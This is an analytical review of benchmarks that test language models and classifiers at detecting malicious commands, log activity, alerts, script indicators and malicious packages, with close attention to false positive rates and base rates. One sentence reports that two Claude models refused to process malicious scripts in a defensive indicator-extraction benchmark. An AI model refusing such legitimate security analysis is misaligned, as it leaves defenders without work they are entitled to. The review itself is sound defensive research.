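A perfect score on 496 harmless commands is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million harmless commands. If a model's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent harmless commands is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless commands without a false alarm, and they would have to resemble the commands in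 the live log.

That standard is realistic for trained classifiers. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, 2024) calls one false alarm in 100,000 "industry-grade" and compares detectors at that rate on enterprise-scale data. The detectors detect only reverse shells, in which a compromised machine connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. All nine models in the aegish benchmark caught every reverse shell, but the benchmark included only 19, and no one measured how many false alarms the models would raise on a dataset as large as Trizna's.

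### What trained classifiers reveal about test data

Tests of conventional classifiers, which don't answer in words, show how much a score depends on the choice of commands. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is especially misleading when attacks are rare, so *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (2024) uses precision and recall on the dangerous commands instead.

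For *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,049 Windows commands, about 15 benign ones for each malicious one, and trained several classifiers on most of them. They also built a separate test based on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure that relied on built-in Windows tools. The test has 50 malicious commands from government and Microsoft reports and 50 benign ones that use the same tools. The validation set in the table is a part of the original collection that the classifiers didn't train on.

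| Classifier | Accuracy on validation set | Accuracy on Volt Typhoon test | Recall on Volt Typhoon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word frequencies) | 98.7% | 70% | 50% |
| BERT (a small language model from 2018) | 99.3% | 74% | 58% |
| SENTINEL | 99.4% | 92% | 94% |

Shoeb and colleagues report that models with over 98% validation accuracy had recall of only 44% to 58% on the new test. An older system, LOLWTC, scored 93.8% on the validation set, the same as a program that calls every command benign. On the balanced test, such a program would score 50%, and LOLWTC scored 52%.

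The 15-to-1 imbalance in the training data, which Shoeb and colleagues blame, can't fully explain why BERT's recall fell to 58%. BERT made about 7 or 8 errors on the 1,058 validation commands, roughly 66 of which were malicious, so its recall on that set was at least 88% even if every error was a missed attack. The fall therefore came mostly from the new commands, where the attacks belonged to a campaign that BERT had not trained on. Its high accuracy on familiar attacks was a poor guide to its recall on unfamiliar ones.

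The benign half of the test was harder as well. Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of recall and the share of benign commands not flagged, so BERT, TF-IDF and SENTINEL each flagged about 10% of the benign commands, or 5 of 50. On the validation set, SENTINEL caught 81.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test sample is small, and Shoeb and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to only about 50 independent commands because many follow the same templates. The 95% confidence interval for SENTINEL's accuracy runs from 84.8% to 96.5%. Even so, benign uses of tools that attackers also use are much better for testing false alarms than commands like `ls ~/Documents`.

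The security company Sophos has used a language model to find harmless commands of this harder kind. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, its researchers Gelman and Bergeron (2025) observe that classifiers usually learn "benign" from common, simple commands and then mistake rare, complicated ones for attacks. During January 2025 they searched about 50 million unique command lines a day for unusual ones, removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's o3-mini label each remaining command as benign or malicious. They added those labeled benign to the training data of a small classifier.

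Because of the cost, Sophos doesn't have the large model judge every command. *Small world*, a companion article by Gelman and Bergeron, explains that security products process billions of events a day and that running a large model on all of them is too expensive for many companies. A large model can instead label data occasionally, and a small, cheap classifier trained on those labels can judge the daily events.

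Gelman and Bergeron report that o3-mini's benign labels had a precision of nearly 100%, which expert analysts confirmed by checking a full week of them. This is limited evidence that a model can judge strange commands reliably from the text, because almost all unusual commands on customers' machines are harmless. If one in a thousand of them were malicious, a program that labelled everything benign would reach 99.9% precision. Gelman and Bergeron give no recall or precision for the malicious labels, so their result doesn't show how well o3-mini recognizes an attack.

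The new data clearly helped the classifier. Gelman and Bergeron measured the gain with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious command higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. On commands that experts had labelled, largely from incident investigations, the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.89. When the original training labels came only from simple text-matching rules, it rose from 0.71 to 0.77, and a scaled-down version of the method that sampled 4 million commands a day gave no improvement. Training on the same unusual commands with all of them labelled benign would show how much of the gain came from o3-mini's judgement and how much from including those commands at all.

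Before the new data was added, the classifier with an AUC of 0.61 on the expert-labelled commands had an AUC of 0.998 on ordinary commands from the three weeks after its training period. Testing it only on ordinary commands would have made it look nearly perfect.

Language models also have difficulty with harmless items that have already triggered an alarm. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) tested an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters on real Windows detections labelled by staff at the security company CrowdStrike. The model was right 62.0% of the time with a hand-written prompt, and 82.6% of the time on later data after extensive training on such detections. The detections include parent processes and other context, so these figures aren't closed-book results for bare commands. But the model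 did poorly before this training even with the extra information, so scores near 100% on easy commands are unlikely to carry over to a real alert queue.

### What isolated items leave out

Testers usually remove duplicates, as Splunk and Shoeb and colleagues did, because otherwise a model could score well by getting a few common commands right. But repetitions matter in a live log, as the nightly inventory script showed, and the false positive rate per execution can be far from the rate per distinct command. The live rate will be lower than the test rate if the model errs on rare commands, and much higher if it errs on one common routine.

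A test on single commands also has to give each one a fixed label, although the right label can depend on what ran before and after it. `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user, is harmless on its own, but it can be part of an attack if it runs just before someone tries to gain administrator rights. A benchmark that labels it benign can't test whether a model would detect the attack, and labeling it malicious rewards false alarms. *LADE* (Gwak, Strier and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model a whole sequence of commands. It instructs the model to treat such dual-use commands as benign by default and to label a sequence an attack only if there is a verifiable link between steps, such as one command creating a file that another runs.

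The benefit of neighbouring commands is less certain. SENTINEL has a component that compares up to five commands from the same hour, and removing it lowered accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test by only two percentage points. But the component's training data included only 355 malicious sequences, and the test was small.

Longer input also gives models new harmless material to misread. Gwak and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook traces of the log collection itself, such as changes to audit settings and exports of log files, for part of an attack. Their prompt now lists the known traces and tells the model to ignore them. A company can write such a list because it knows how it collects its logs, but each company needs a different list, so a public set of labelled commands can't supply it.

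## Tests on alerts and system logs

A suspicious command usually reaches an analyst inside an alert or a stretch of log, with ordinary activity on either side. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 gave models this kind of input and no way to look anything up, so the verdicts are still closed-book. (In ALERT-BENCH and a workflow from Oslo, models query the logs themselves.)

### Attacks among blocks of ordinary log

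AuditBench, which Anand and colleagues released in June 2026, has 51 scenarios, each a recording of four seconds to 36 minutes of activity on a Windows or Linux machine. The researchers staged 25 on their own virtual machines. They took the other 26 from OpTC, a very large public log collection from DARPA, the US military's research agency. OpTC includes a timeline of the attacks staged in it.

These logs are more detailed than process creation records because they also list the files each program reads or writes and the network connections it makes. A few minutes of logging on Windows can produce more than a million lines, so the researchers converted the logs into a compact form in which each line names a program, an action, and the file, process or network address the action affected.

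The study tested five models from 2025. In triage, a model must decide whether a recording shows an attack. In three other tasks, it must pick out particular actions: persistence, lateral movement (an intruder's step from one machine to another) and exfiltration (copying data out). Long recordings don't fit into one prompt, so a script cut them into blocks of 400 lines and the model judged each block separately. In triage, a model counts as catching an attack if it rates any block of the recording as highly suspicious. Each harmless block it rates that way counts as a false positive.

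| Model | Lab attacks caught | Harmless lab blocks flagged | OpTC attacks caught | Harmless OpTC blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |

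All five models caught all five OpTC attacks, but the scoring makes this easy for a model that flags a lot. Each attack recording has between three and seven blocks, and the attack counts as caught if the model flags any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80% of harmless blocks. A program that flagged blocks at random at that rate would catch all five attacks 99 times out of 100, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is almost no evidence that it could tell these attacks from ordinary activity. At GPT-5's rate of 8%, random flagging would catch all five only about once in 200 tries, so GPT-5's result is good evidence that it could. Five attacks are also too few to measure recall precisely, since a model with a true recall of only 55% would still catch all five about one time in 20.

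GPT-5 raised 12 false alarms on the 145 harmless blocks, which cover only six minutes and 40 seconds of activity, so it raised one about every 33 seconds. Half of the ten harmless recordings come from moments when another detector had already raised a false alarm, which may make them harder than average. The benchmark also assumes that an alert has led the analyst to this part of the log, so its results are not a forecast of how a model would perform when scanning everything.

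Llama 4 Maverick had a perfect score in the lab but raised 24 false alarms on OpTC. The harmless lab recordings show someone reading email, browsing the web, running Python scripts, updating packages or playing Sudoku, while OpTC contains the oddly named scripts and scheduled tasks of a managed network. The lab sample is also small, and no flags in 21 blocks is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 13%.

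The format of the log mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 18 of 21 blocks when it read the same five harmless lab recordings in compact form, but only 2 of 32 when it read them in their original, wordier raw form. Little of this difference comes from raw blocks covering less activity, since the model still flagged 26 of 39 compact blocks when they were half as long. GPT-5 mini missed all three Linux attacks in compact form but caught all three in raw form, with no false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact logs. A false positive rate measured on one format may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and events.

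The other tasks varied widely in difficulty. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both cases of exfiltration in the OpTC data and raised no false alarms in 59,948 lines. For persistence, GPT-5 found three of the four cases and raised three false alarms, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four and raised 34 false alarms. No model found more than 7 of the 19 lateral movements.

Anand and colleagues also compared the best of the three smaller models with the best of the two larger ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The smaller models scored higher on three of the four tasks with compact lab logs, and the larger ones scored higher on three with raw lab logs. On OpTC, each group scored higher on one task and they tied on two. The smaller group had three chances at a high score while the larger group had two, and detecting or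 missing one attack changes recall by 20 percentage points on most lab tasks. The results give a team good reason to try a cheaper model first, but they are not enough to show that size makes no difference.

### Grading suspicion

The first version of the prompts defined the task, described the log format and instructed the model to report findings with an explanation. For the second version, two researchers studied false positives from two lab scenarios per task and rewrote the prompts. They described the attackers' behaviour in more detail, told the model to ignore certain harmless things such as temporary files, and had it write the evidence for and against before rating suspicion as low, medium or high. Only "high" counted as a flag.

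On compact logs, results on persistence and exfiltration improved for all four models that were tested with both versions (GPT-5 was left out because of the cost). Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.58 for persistence and to 0.62 for exfiltration. Results on raw logs also improved, except that Llama 4 Maverick's score for persistence fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Triage results on compact logs were mixed. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 0.17 to 0.45, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

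Anand and colleagues credit mainly the added detail. The three-level verdict may matter at least as much, because it lets a model mention something slightly odd without raising an alarm. The benchmark's own figures allow a rough check. If "medium" also counts as a flag, most of the gain on persistence disappears:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt, "high" only | Second prompt, "high" or "medium" |
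|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

(F1 scores for persistence on compact logs, lab and OpTC together.)

Some models keep more of their gain on exfiltration. Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from 0.13 to 0.44 and falls back only to 0.34, so the detailed instructions probably did help there. The improvement may also be slightly inflated, because the test includes the lab scenarios whose errors guided the rewriting.

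### Names that sound malicious

To find out why models raise false alarms, Anand and colleagues checked which false positives the five models shared on the compact logs. Of these errors, 350 came from only one or two models each, and 19 came from at least four. The researchers then compared the models' stated evidence and reasoning for those 19, all from OpTC, with the log. They found that 18 rested heavily on the names of scripts, processes or tasks.

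The scheduled task `clear_logs`, which Gemini 2.5 Pro considered highly incriminating, is one of them. GPT-5 flagged the same event, citing the batch file that the task ran, `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat`, "whose name implies deletion of security log archives". An intruder might delete such archives to cover their tracks, but a maintenance job might also delete them to free disk space, and it would probably have a name like this.

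In 17 of the 19 cases, the models also cited the sequence of events. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, flagged signs of keylogging or stealthy scripting in a chain from `explorer.exe` through `WScript.exe` to a script called `invis.vbs`. Windows normally records the first two steps when a user double-clicks a script, so most of the suspicion must come from the script's name.

Four of the 19 may not be errors. In these cases, someone disabled system integrity checks, changed Outlook's anti-spam settings or used PowerShell to open an outgoing network connection. The researchers admit that such activity is hard to label without outside context and that security teams might treat it differently. They kept the label "benign" because DARPA's documentation marks that part of the data as free of attacks. Many teams would want an alert when someone disables integrity checks, whatever the reason.

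A model's stated reasons don't prove what caused its verdict. A direct test would change `clear_logs` to a neutral name and run the model again. Nikitchuk ran a similar test in the 2025 thesis, using GPT-4o and Windows event logs of simulated attacks. GPT-4o flagged all 1,064 attacks when the logs included the names of the attack collection and its tools. It flagged 816 (77%) after Nikitchuk replaced the collection's name and related words, and 772 (73%) after Nikitchuk also replaced the names of hacking tools such as Mimikatz. The replacement list included ordinary words such as "team" and "payload", so damage to the text may explain part of the drop.

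More than a quarter of the detections therefore depended on names, and in those cases the names were good evidence. A model told to ignore names would lose correct detections. It would have to learn that `Mimikatz` is much stronger evidence than `clear_logs`, since administrators have many reasons to clear logs and few to extract passwords from memory, as `Mimikatz` does. Attackers can also rename their tools, and neither test includes attacks designed to fool a language model.

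In the same test, GPT-4o raised false alarms on only 4 of 1,064 harmless blocks of 83 log entries each. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the attack logs came from five kinds of Windows log on a virtual machine, while the harmless ones came from Nikitchuk's own computer and included only two of those kinds. GPT-4o could have recognized many harmless blocks by the type of entry in them.

Nikitchuk also tried a prompt that took the model through an investigation step by step. Recall rose from 73% to 96%, and the number of false alarms rose from 4 to 66. This is a clear improvement on a test set that is half attacks, but if only one block in a thousand were malicious, the step-by-step prompt would lower precision from about 16% to 1.5%. Adding five example logs per attack category to this prompt gave a recall of 89% with only one false alarm, while adding examples without the steps slightly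 lowered recall. The combination of steps and examples looks best, but the unfair comparison affects this result too.

When models did catch an attack in AuditBench, they usually explained it well. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 1 to 5 against a description of what had happened, and the averages ranged from 3.8 for triage to 4.6 for lateral movement. Two of the researchers also rated 30 of the explanations, and Gemini's grades were nearly always within one point of theirs. Some averages are based on very few cases, such as GPT-5's 5.0 for lateral movement, which covers only the two attacks it found. The scores also leave out false alarms, so an analyst can't use them to judge whether a convincing explanation means that the alarm is real.

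### Agreement between models

Few false alarms were common to most models, so Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce them. The low overlap is limited evidence for this, because at least 224 of the 350 false alarms on the compact logs came from the two Gemini models alone. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick raised only 126 between them. A team could avoid most of the false alarms by not using the Gemini models.

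In OpTC triage, a rule requiring at least four models to agree would leave 14 false alarms, two more than GPT-5 raised on its own. For lateral movement, the rule would catch at most two of the 19 attacks, because GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick found only one each. The researchers didn't test any combination of models, and a different rule or choice of models might do better.

A cheaper alternative is to ask one model several times and keep the majority answer. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one, three, five and seven answers. Going from one to three helped GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a great deal, because their single answers had been close to random. Claude Opus 4.6 was already stable with one answer, and going beyond three made almost no difference for any of the models. Voting removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it can't correct a model that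 misreads `clear_logs` every time.

Sun and colleagues found that asking models to review their own answers helped some models and hurt another. They measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. GPT-5.2's MCC rose from 0.51 to 0.68 when it reviewed each answer before the vote, but fell slightly when it reviewed only the result of the vote. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with a review after the vote, which raised its MCC from 0.43 to 0.55. Claude's MCC fell with both methods, although its precision rose a little. A team would have to test self-review on its own model before relying on it.

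### Rare events in long logs

*HIDBench*, published in May 2026, tests nine models on much longer stretches of log than AuditBench does. Most of its data comes from two DARPA exercises, E3 and E5, in which a team of testers attacked machines while logging tools recorded the activity. Each exercise supplies three log sets (CADETS, THEIA and TRACE). Each set contains roughly 39,000 to 121,000 items, of which between 3 and 64 are malicious.

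Sun and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took the period of the attack and added equally long periods before and after it.
2. The model picked out suspicious command lines "without internet search".
3. A program added the processes, files and connections linked to those commands.
4. The model received the result as text, with an instruction to use only that information, and wrote an account of the attack and a list of indicators.
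5. The researchers repeated this and took a majority vote, normally over three answers.

Every stretch of log contains an attack, so the test can't show what the models would report on a quiet day.

Averaged over all models and log sets, precision fell from about 83% on E3 to 15% on E5, while the false positive rate rose from 0.008% to 0.128%. The paper's text gives precision averages of 89% and 61%, but its results table doesn't support them. Sun and colleagues blame noisier logs and attacks that look more like normal behaviour. Two conventional detectors also did worse on E5. Orthrus fell from 66% to 43% and Velox from 85% to 12%, even though both had first trained on attack-free logs from the same machines.

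High precision on E3 didn't mean that the models found most of the attack. The paper doesn't report recall, but it can be estimated, because when attacks are rare

MCC ≈ √(precision × recall)

and therefore recall ≈ MCC² / precision. GPT-4.1 had perfect precision on the E3 version of THEIA and an MCC of 0.25, which gives a recall of about 6%, or 4 of 64 malicious items. The same calculation, checked against the false positive rates, gives these counts:

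| Model | E3 THEIA: found, of 64 | E3 THEIA: false alarms | E5 THEIA: found, of 56 | E5 THEIA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3 | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 4 | 4 | 440 |

Finding 4 of 56 items may be enough to start an investigation, since an analyst can trace the rest from one malicious process. False alarms matter more for daily work. On E5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the same number of malicious items, but an analyst would have to check 19 findings from Claude and 444 from Gemini.

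Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate in that test was only 0.39%, but even a rate of 0.1% would produce many false alarms in a log. The five randomly chosen minutes of harmless OpTC activity in AuditBench average about 6,800 compact lines each. At 0.1%, a model would raise about seven false alarms a minute, or nearly 10,000 a day, for a single machine. By the base-rate formula, if 20 of 100,000 events are malicious, a model with perfect recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of only 17%.

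Sun and colleagues classify the models by false positive rate as conservative, balanced or over-sensitive. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 count as conservative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as over-sensitive. A model counts as over-sensitive if its rate is 2% or more on any one log set. The smallest set, a simulated one called HW17, has only 465 harmless events, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was classified as over-sensitive because of ten false alarms there, the fewest that reach 2%.

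The labels also don't account for the additional attacks a model finds by flagging more events. On HW17, Claude Opus 4.6 found 7 of 16 malicious events with 3 false alarms. GPT-5.2 found 13 with 10 false alarms, so it counts as over-sensitive under the same rule. If a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, many teams would prefer GPT-5.2's result.

Drawing inferences from the surrounding log helped DeepSeek identify real signs of an attack but also caused some false alarms. Sun and colleagues read the model's reasoning on four attacks in the E3 version of CADETS and separated indicators that were plainly visible from those the model had inferred from context. In one attack, the intruders had taken over the web server program nginx. The model correctly inferred that several outside addresses were suspicious because only the hijacked server had contacted them. But it also listed `/etc/hosts`,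 a standard system file, and parts of the mail server, mainly because they were active at the same time.

### Alerts judged one at a time

An alert contains less text than a block of log, but it reports an event that a detection rule has already flagged and includes a description of what looks wrong. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts from a small lab network at the University of Gloucestershire. Most came from Wazuh, an open-source monitoring platform. The researchers produced 104 real alerts by running attacks, many of them from Atomic Red Team, which Nikitchuk also used. The other 74 were false alarms from normal operation and a few staged situations, such as an administrator mistyping a password three times or a user running an encoded PowerShell script that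 moves the mouse to keep the screen unlocked.

Each model saw one alert at a time, with a two-sentence instruction and no examples.

| Model | Real attacks missed | False alarms accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.7% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
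| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2% | 10.8% |

Olmo 3 missed the fewest attacks because it called 167 of the 178 alerts real, so answering "real" every time would have been nearly as useful. DeepSeek-R1 dismissed almost half of the attacks. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but OpenAI withdrew it shortly after the test. Most of the other models are also from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

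Rieger and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine, a standard and much simpler classifier, on word frequencies in the alerts. It did better overall than any of the language models, missing about 11% of the attacks and accepting 13.5% of the false alarms as real. Unlike the language models, it had the advantage of learning from labelled alerts from the same lab, where a particular rule or program name may have appeared only during attacks. The result is still relevant to a team with a few hundred labelled alerts of its own, since training such a classifier takes very little computing power.

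The models also had to rate each alert as low, medium, high or critical. None got more than half of the ratings right, although answering "low" every time would have scored 76%. Rieger and colleagues conclude that models tend to exaggerate severity. However, they used Wazuh's severity levels as the correct answers, and the models couldn't see those levels. Wazuh rated 136 alerts as low, but only 74 alerts in the whole set were false alarms, so at least 62 real attacks were rated low. A model that rated one of those attacks "high" was marked wrong.

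## Checks of the indicators and reasons that models give

A model can reach the right verdict and still give an analyst bad evidence for it. Suppose it correctly calls a script malicious but gets one letter wrong in the domain the script contacts. Searching the network logs for the misspelled domain will find no infected machines, and blocking it may cut off an unrelated site. Several studies have therefore checked the indicators and reasons that models give separately from their verdicts.

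To check indicators, researchers usually have experts read each sample and list the real ones. They then compare every indicator in the model's answer with both the list and the sample. If they only searched the sample, they would accept harmless strings that appear in it and reject real indicators that the attacker encoded.

### Recovering indicators from malicious scripts

*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this method to 634 malicious scripts. Of these, 251 are recent scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript (an older Windows scripting language), collected between November 2025 and March 2026. The other 383 are JavaScript from 2015 to 2017. Two security experts worked through the scripts and listed the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files that matter, but only where the script alone determines the value. An address that a script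 fetches from a server while running doesn't count. The scoring uses 2,580 indicators, which fall into three levels:

- **Direct** (33%): the indicator appears in the script as plain text.
- **Fixed-transform** (19%): standard operations reveal it, such as joining `"exam"` and `"ple.com"` or decoding Base64.
- **Program-dependent** (48%): a reader has to follow the script's own logic, for instance a loop that builds an address letter by letter.

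A program with a fixed set of decoding rules assigned the levels, so "program-dependent" means only that those rules did not reveal the indicator. The models had to work from the text without running the script. This table gives the share of indicators that four of the ten models recovered:

| How the script hides the indicator | Indicators | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 480B | Qwen3 8B |
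|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 66.9% |
| One rearrangement of text | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 68.3% | 27.8% |
| One decoding | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |
| Two standard operations | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 54.5% | 2.6% |
| Three or more | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| The script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 13.8% | 1.5% |

The smallest of these models missed a third of the visible indicators. The strongest models found about nine in ten of those but had trouble tracking values over many steps. Of 150 indicators that scripts build in a loop, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 17%.

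GPT-5.6 Terra had the best F1 score, 0.654, with a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 62.4%. At those rates it reported about 1,600 correct indicators and 740 wrong ones, or more than one wrong indicator per script. Some of the errors are minor, because the scoring is strict. For example, if an attacker sends stolen data through the messaging service Telegram, the full web address counts as an indicator, but Telegram's domain counts as a false positive because the attacker doesn't control it. Kim and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but left them out because both models refused to process the samples.

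### Where the wrong indicators come from

Kim and colleagues also sorted the false positives by origin. A program applied ten rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matched determined the category:

| Category | What the model reported | Example | Traceable to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | A real indicator under the wrong heading | An IP address listed as a domain | Yes |
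| Normalization error | A malformed indicator that a simple clean-up would fix | `htps:/a.co` for `https://a.co` | Yes |
| Granularity | The right place, but too broad or too narrow | `a.b.com/x` for `a.b.com/x/y` | Yes |
| Near-copy | A real indicator with characters cut or changed | `sports.ca` for `24sports.ca` | Yes |
| Benign shared service | A legitimate service that the script mentions | `ifconfig.me/ip` | Yes |
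| Source non-IOC | Other harmless text from the script | `fileserver` | Yes |
| Prompt echo | An example from the model's instructions | `cdn.example.test` | No |
| Generic placeholder | A stock address or well-known service | `192.168.1.1` | No |
| Ungrounded invalid | A malformed string with no source | `maa1` | No |
| Unattributed | A specific, believable value with no source | `downprofits.ru` | No |

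In prompt echo, a model returns one of the sample indicators that its instructions include to show what an answer should look like. Weaker models often do this when they can't work out the real address. It happened mostly with program-dependent indicators and rarely with plainly visible ones, so the models seem to use the samples in place of answers they can't find.

Prompt echo made up 53% of the false positives from Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, but only about 8% of those from Qwen3-Coder 480B. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the larger one made more errors in total. The published precision and recall imply that the smaller model reported roughly 890 wrong indicators, about 470 of them echoes, and the larger one roughly 1,150, about 90 of them echoes. The smaller model therefore made about 420 errors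 of other kinds, compared with about 1,050 for the larger one. The smaller model's count is lower partly because it gave no usable answer for 29% of the scripts, which therefore added no wrong indicators to its total.

A team can automatically compare each reported indicator with the prompt and remove any that the model copied from it. The team could also leave sample indicators out of the prompt, but the model might then invent indicators, which would be harder to catch.

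The three strongest models, GPT-5.6 Terra and two versions of Gemini 2.5, seldom copied from the prompt. Many of their false positives were near-copies or had the wrong granularity, and unattributed values became more common as the indicators became harder to recover. Such errors take longer to check: an analyst will recognize `cdn.example.test` as a placeholder immediately, but has to go back to the script to see that `sports.ca` should have been `24sports.ca`. A stronger model's output may therefore need more careful review, even if it contains fewer mistakes.

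Kim and colleagues gave the small Qwen3 8B tools that decode and join strings without running any code. Echoes fell sharply, and recall on plainly visible indicators rose from 67% to 73%. But recall on fixed-transform indicators fell, partly because the extra steps produced more unusable answers. Additional training on malicious JavaScript raised recall on these indicators from 17% to 22%. Tools and training together raised precision from 31% to 48%, so more than half of the reported indicators were still wrong. Recall on program-dependent indicators stayed between 1% and 3% throughout.

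### Right verdicts with wrong evidence

A 2026 test compared models' verdicts on software packages with the evidence they gave. The packages came from PyPI, a public collection for Python where attackers upload malicious packages in the hope that developers will install them. Thirteen models judged 4,070 packages, of which 370 were malicious. They caught most of the malicious ones but often flagged harmless ones too, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Their F1 score was 0.69 for naming the type of malicious behaviour and 0.48 for identifying the specific lines of code.

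The models did well on fixed patterns, such as a call that runs a shell command, and badly when the answer depended on the author's purpose. A package that downloads a driver during installation can use the same functions as a payload dropper, which downloads malware. A model that goes by the functions alone would label both as payload droppers.

The researchers also reviewed 100 explanations from Llama 3.3 and rated 83 correct, 6 partly correct and 11 wrong. In one wrong explanation, the model treated a Base64 decoding step as malicious without examining the decoded content, which was harmless. In another, it flagged as suspicious a standard line stating that the package runs on Windows.

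A correct verdict on a whole package can hide many errors of this kind. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested two OpenAI models from late 2023 on 5,115 npm packages, and counted a package as flagged if any file in it received a malware score above 0.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught nearly the same number of the 2,180 malicious packages, 2,128 and 2,089. But GPT-3.5 gave high scores to 2,226 files and GPT-4 to only 1,025. Nearly all of the extra files were `package.json`, which lists a package's name, version and dependencies, and GPT-3.5 had flagged them for reasons such as odd names and version numbers. It had usually flagged the malicious file too, so its verdict on the package was right, but a reviewer had about twice as many files to read.

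GPT-4 correctly described one malicious file as collecting sensitive user information and sending it elsewhere, but gave it a score of 0.4, which was below the threshold. A team that reads only the scores would miss such a case, which an analyst might catch by reading the explanation.

### Deleting the code that a model blames

Researchers can also test an explanation by deleting the code it blames and checking whether the script still looks malicious. In 2026, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, in *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, did this with 196 malicious PowerShell scripts from public repositories. They also used 200 benign scripts to measure false alarms. The procedure had four steps:

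1. They removed comments and blank lines from the scripts.
2. A model judged each script, marked the lines responsible for any malicious behaviour and explained what they did.
3. A program deleted the marked lines.
4. VirusTotal scanned the shortened script, and the researchers compared its score with that of the original. The score is the share of antivirus products that call a file malicious.

The original malicious scripts had an average score of 40.3%.

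| Model | Benign scripts flagged | Malicious scripts missed | Lines deleted | Fall in VirusTotal score | Scripts that fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 29.4% | 27.6 points | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 26.2 points | 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 3.0% | 12.4% | 15.8% | 25.0 points | 15.8% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.5% | 14.3% | 20.8% | 25.8 points | 15.1% |
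| Gemma 3 27B | 28.1% | 2.6% | 15.9% | 23.3 points | 15.1% |

(The accuracy figures in the paper are up to two percentage points lower than these error rates imply, so small differences between the models mean little.)

Deleting the lines that the models marked as suspicious cut the average score by more than half. Llama 3.3 lowered the score nearly as much as GPT-OSS with half as many deletions, so it seems to have located the suspicious code more precisely. When Wang and colleagues asked for high-confidence lines only, Llama 3.3 marked 7.3% of the code, and deleting those lines still lowered the score by 23.5 points, so a small part of each script accounted for most of the effect.

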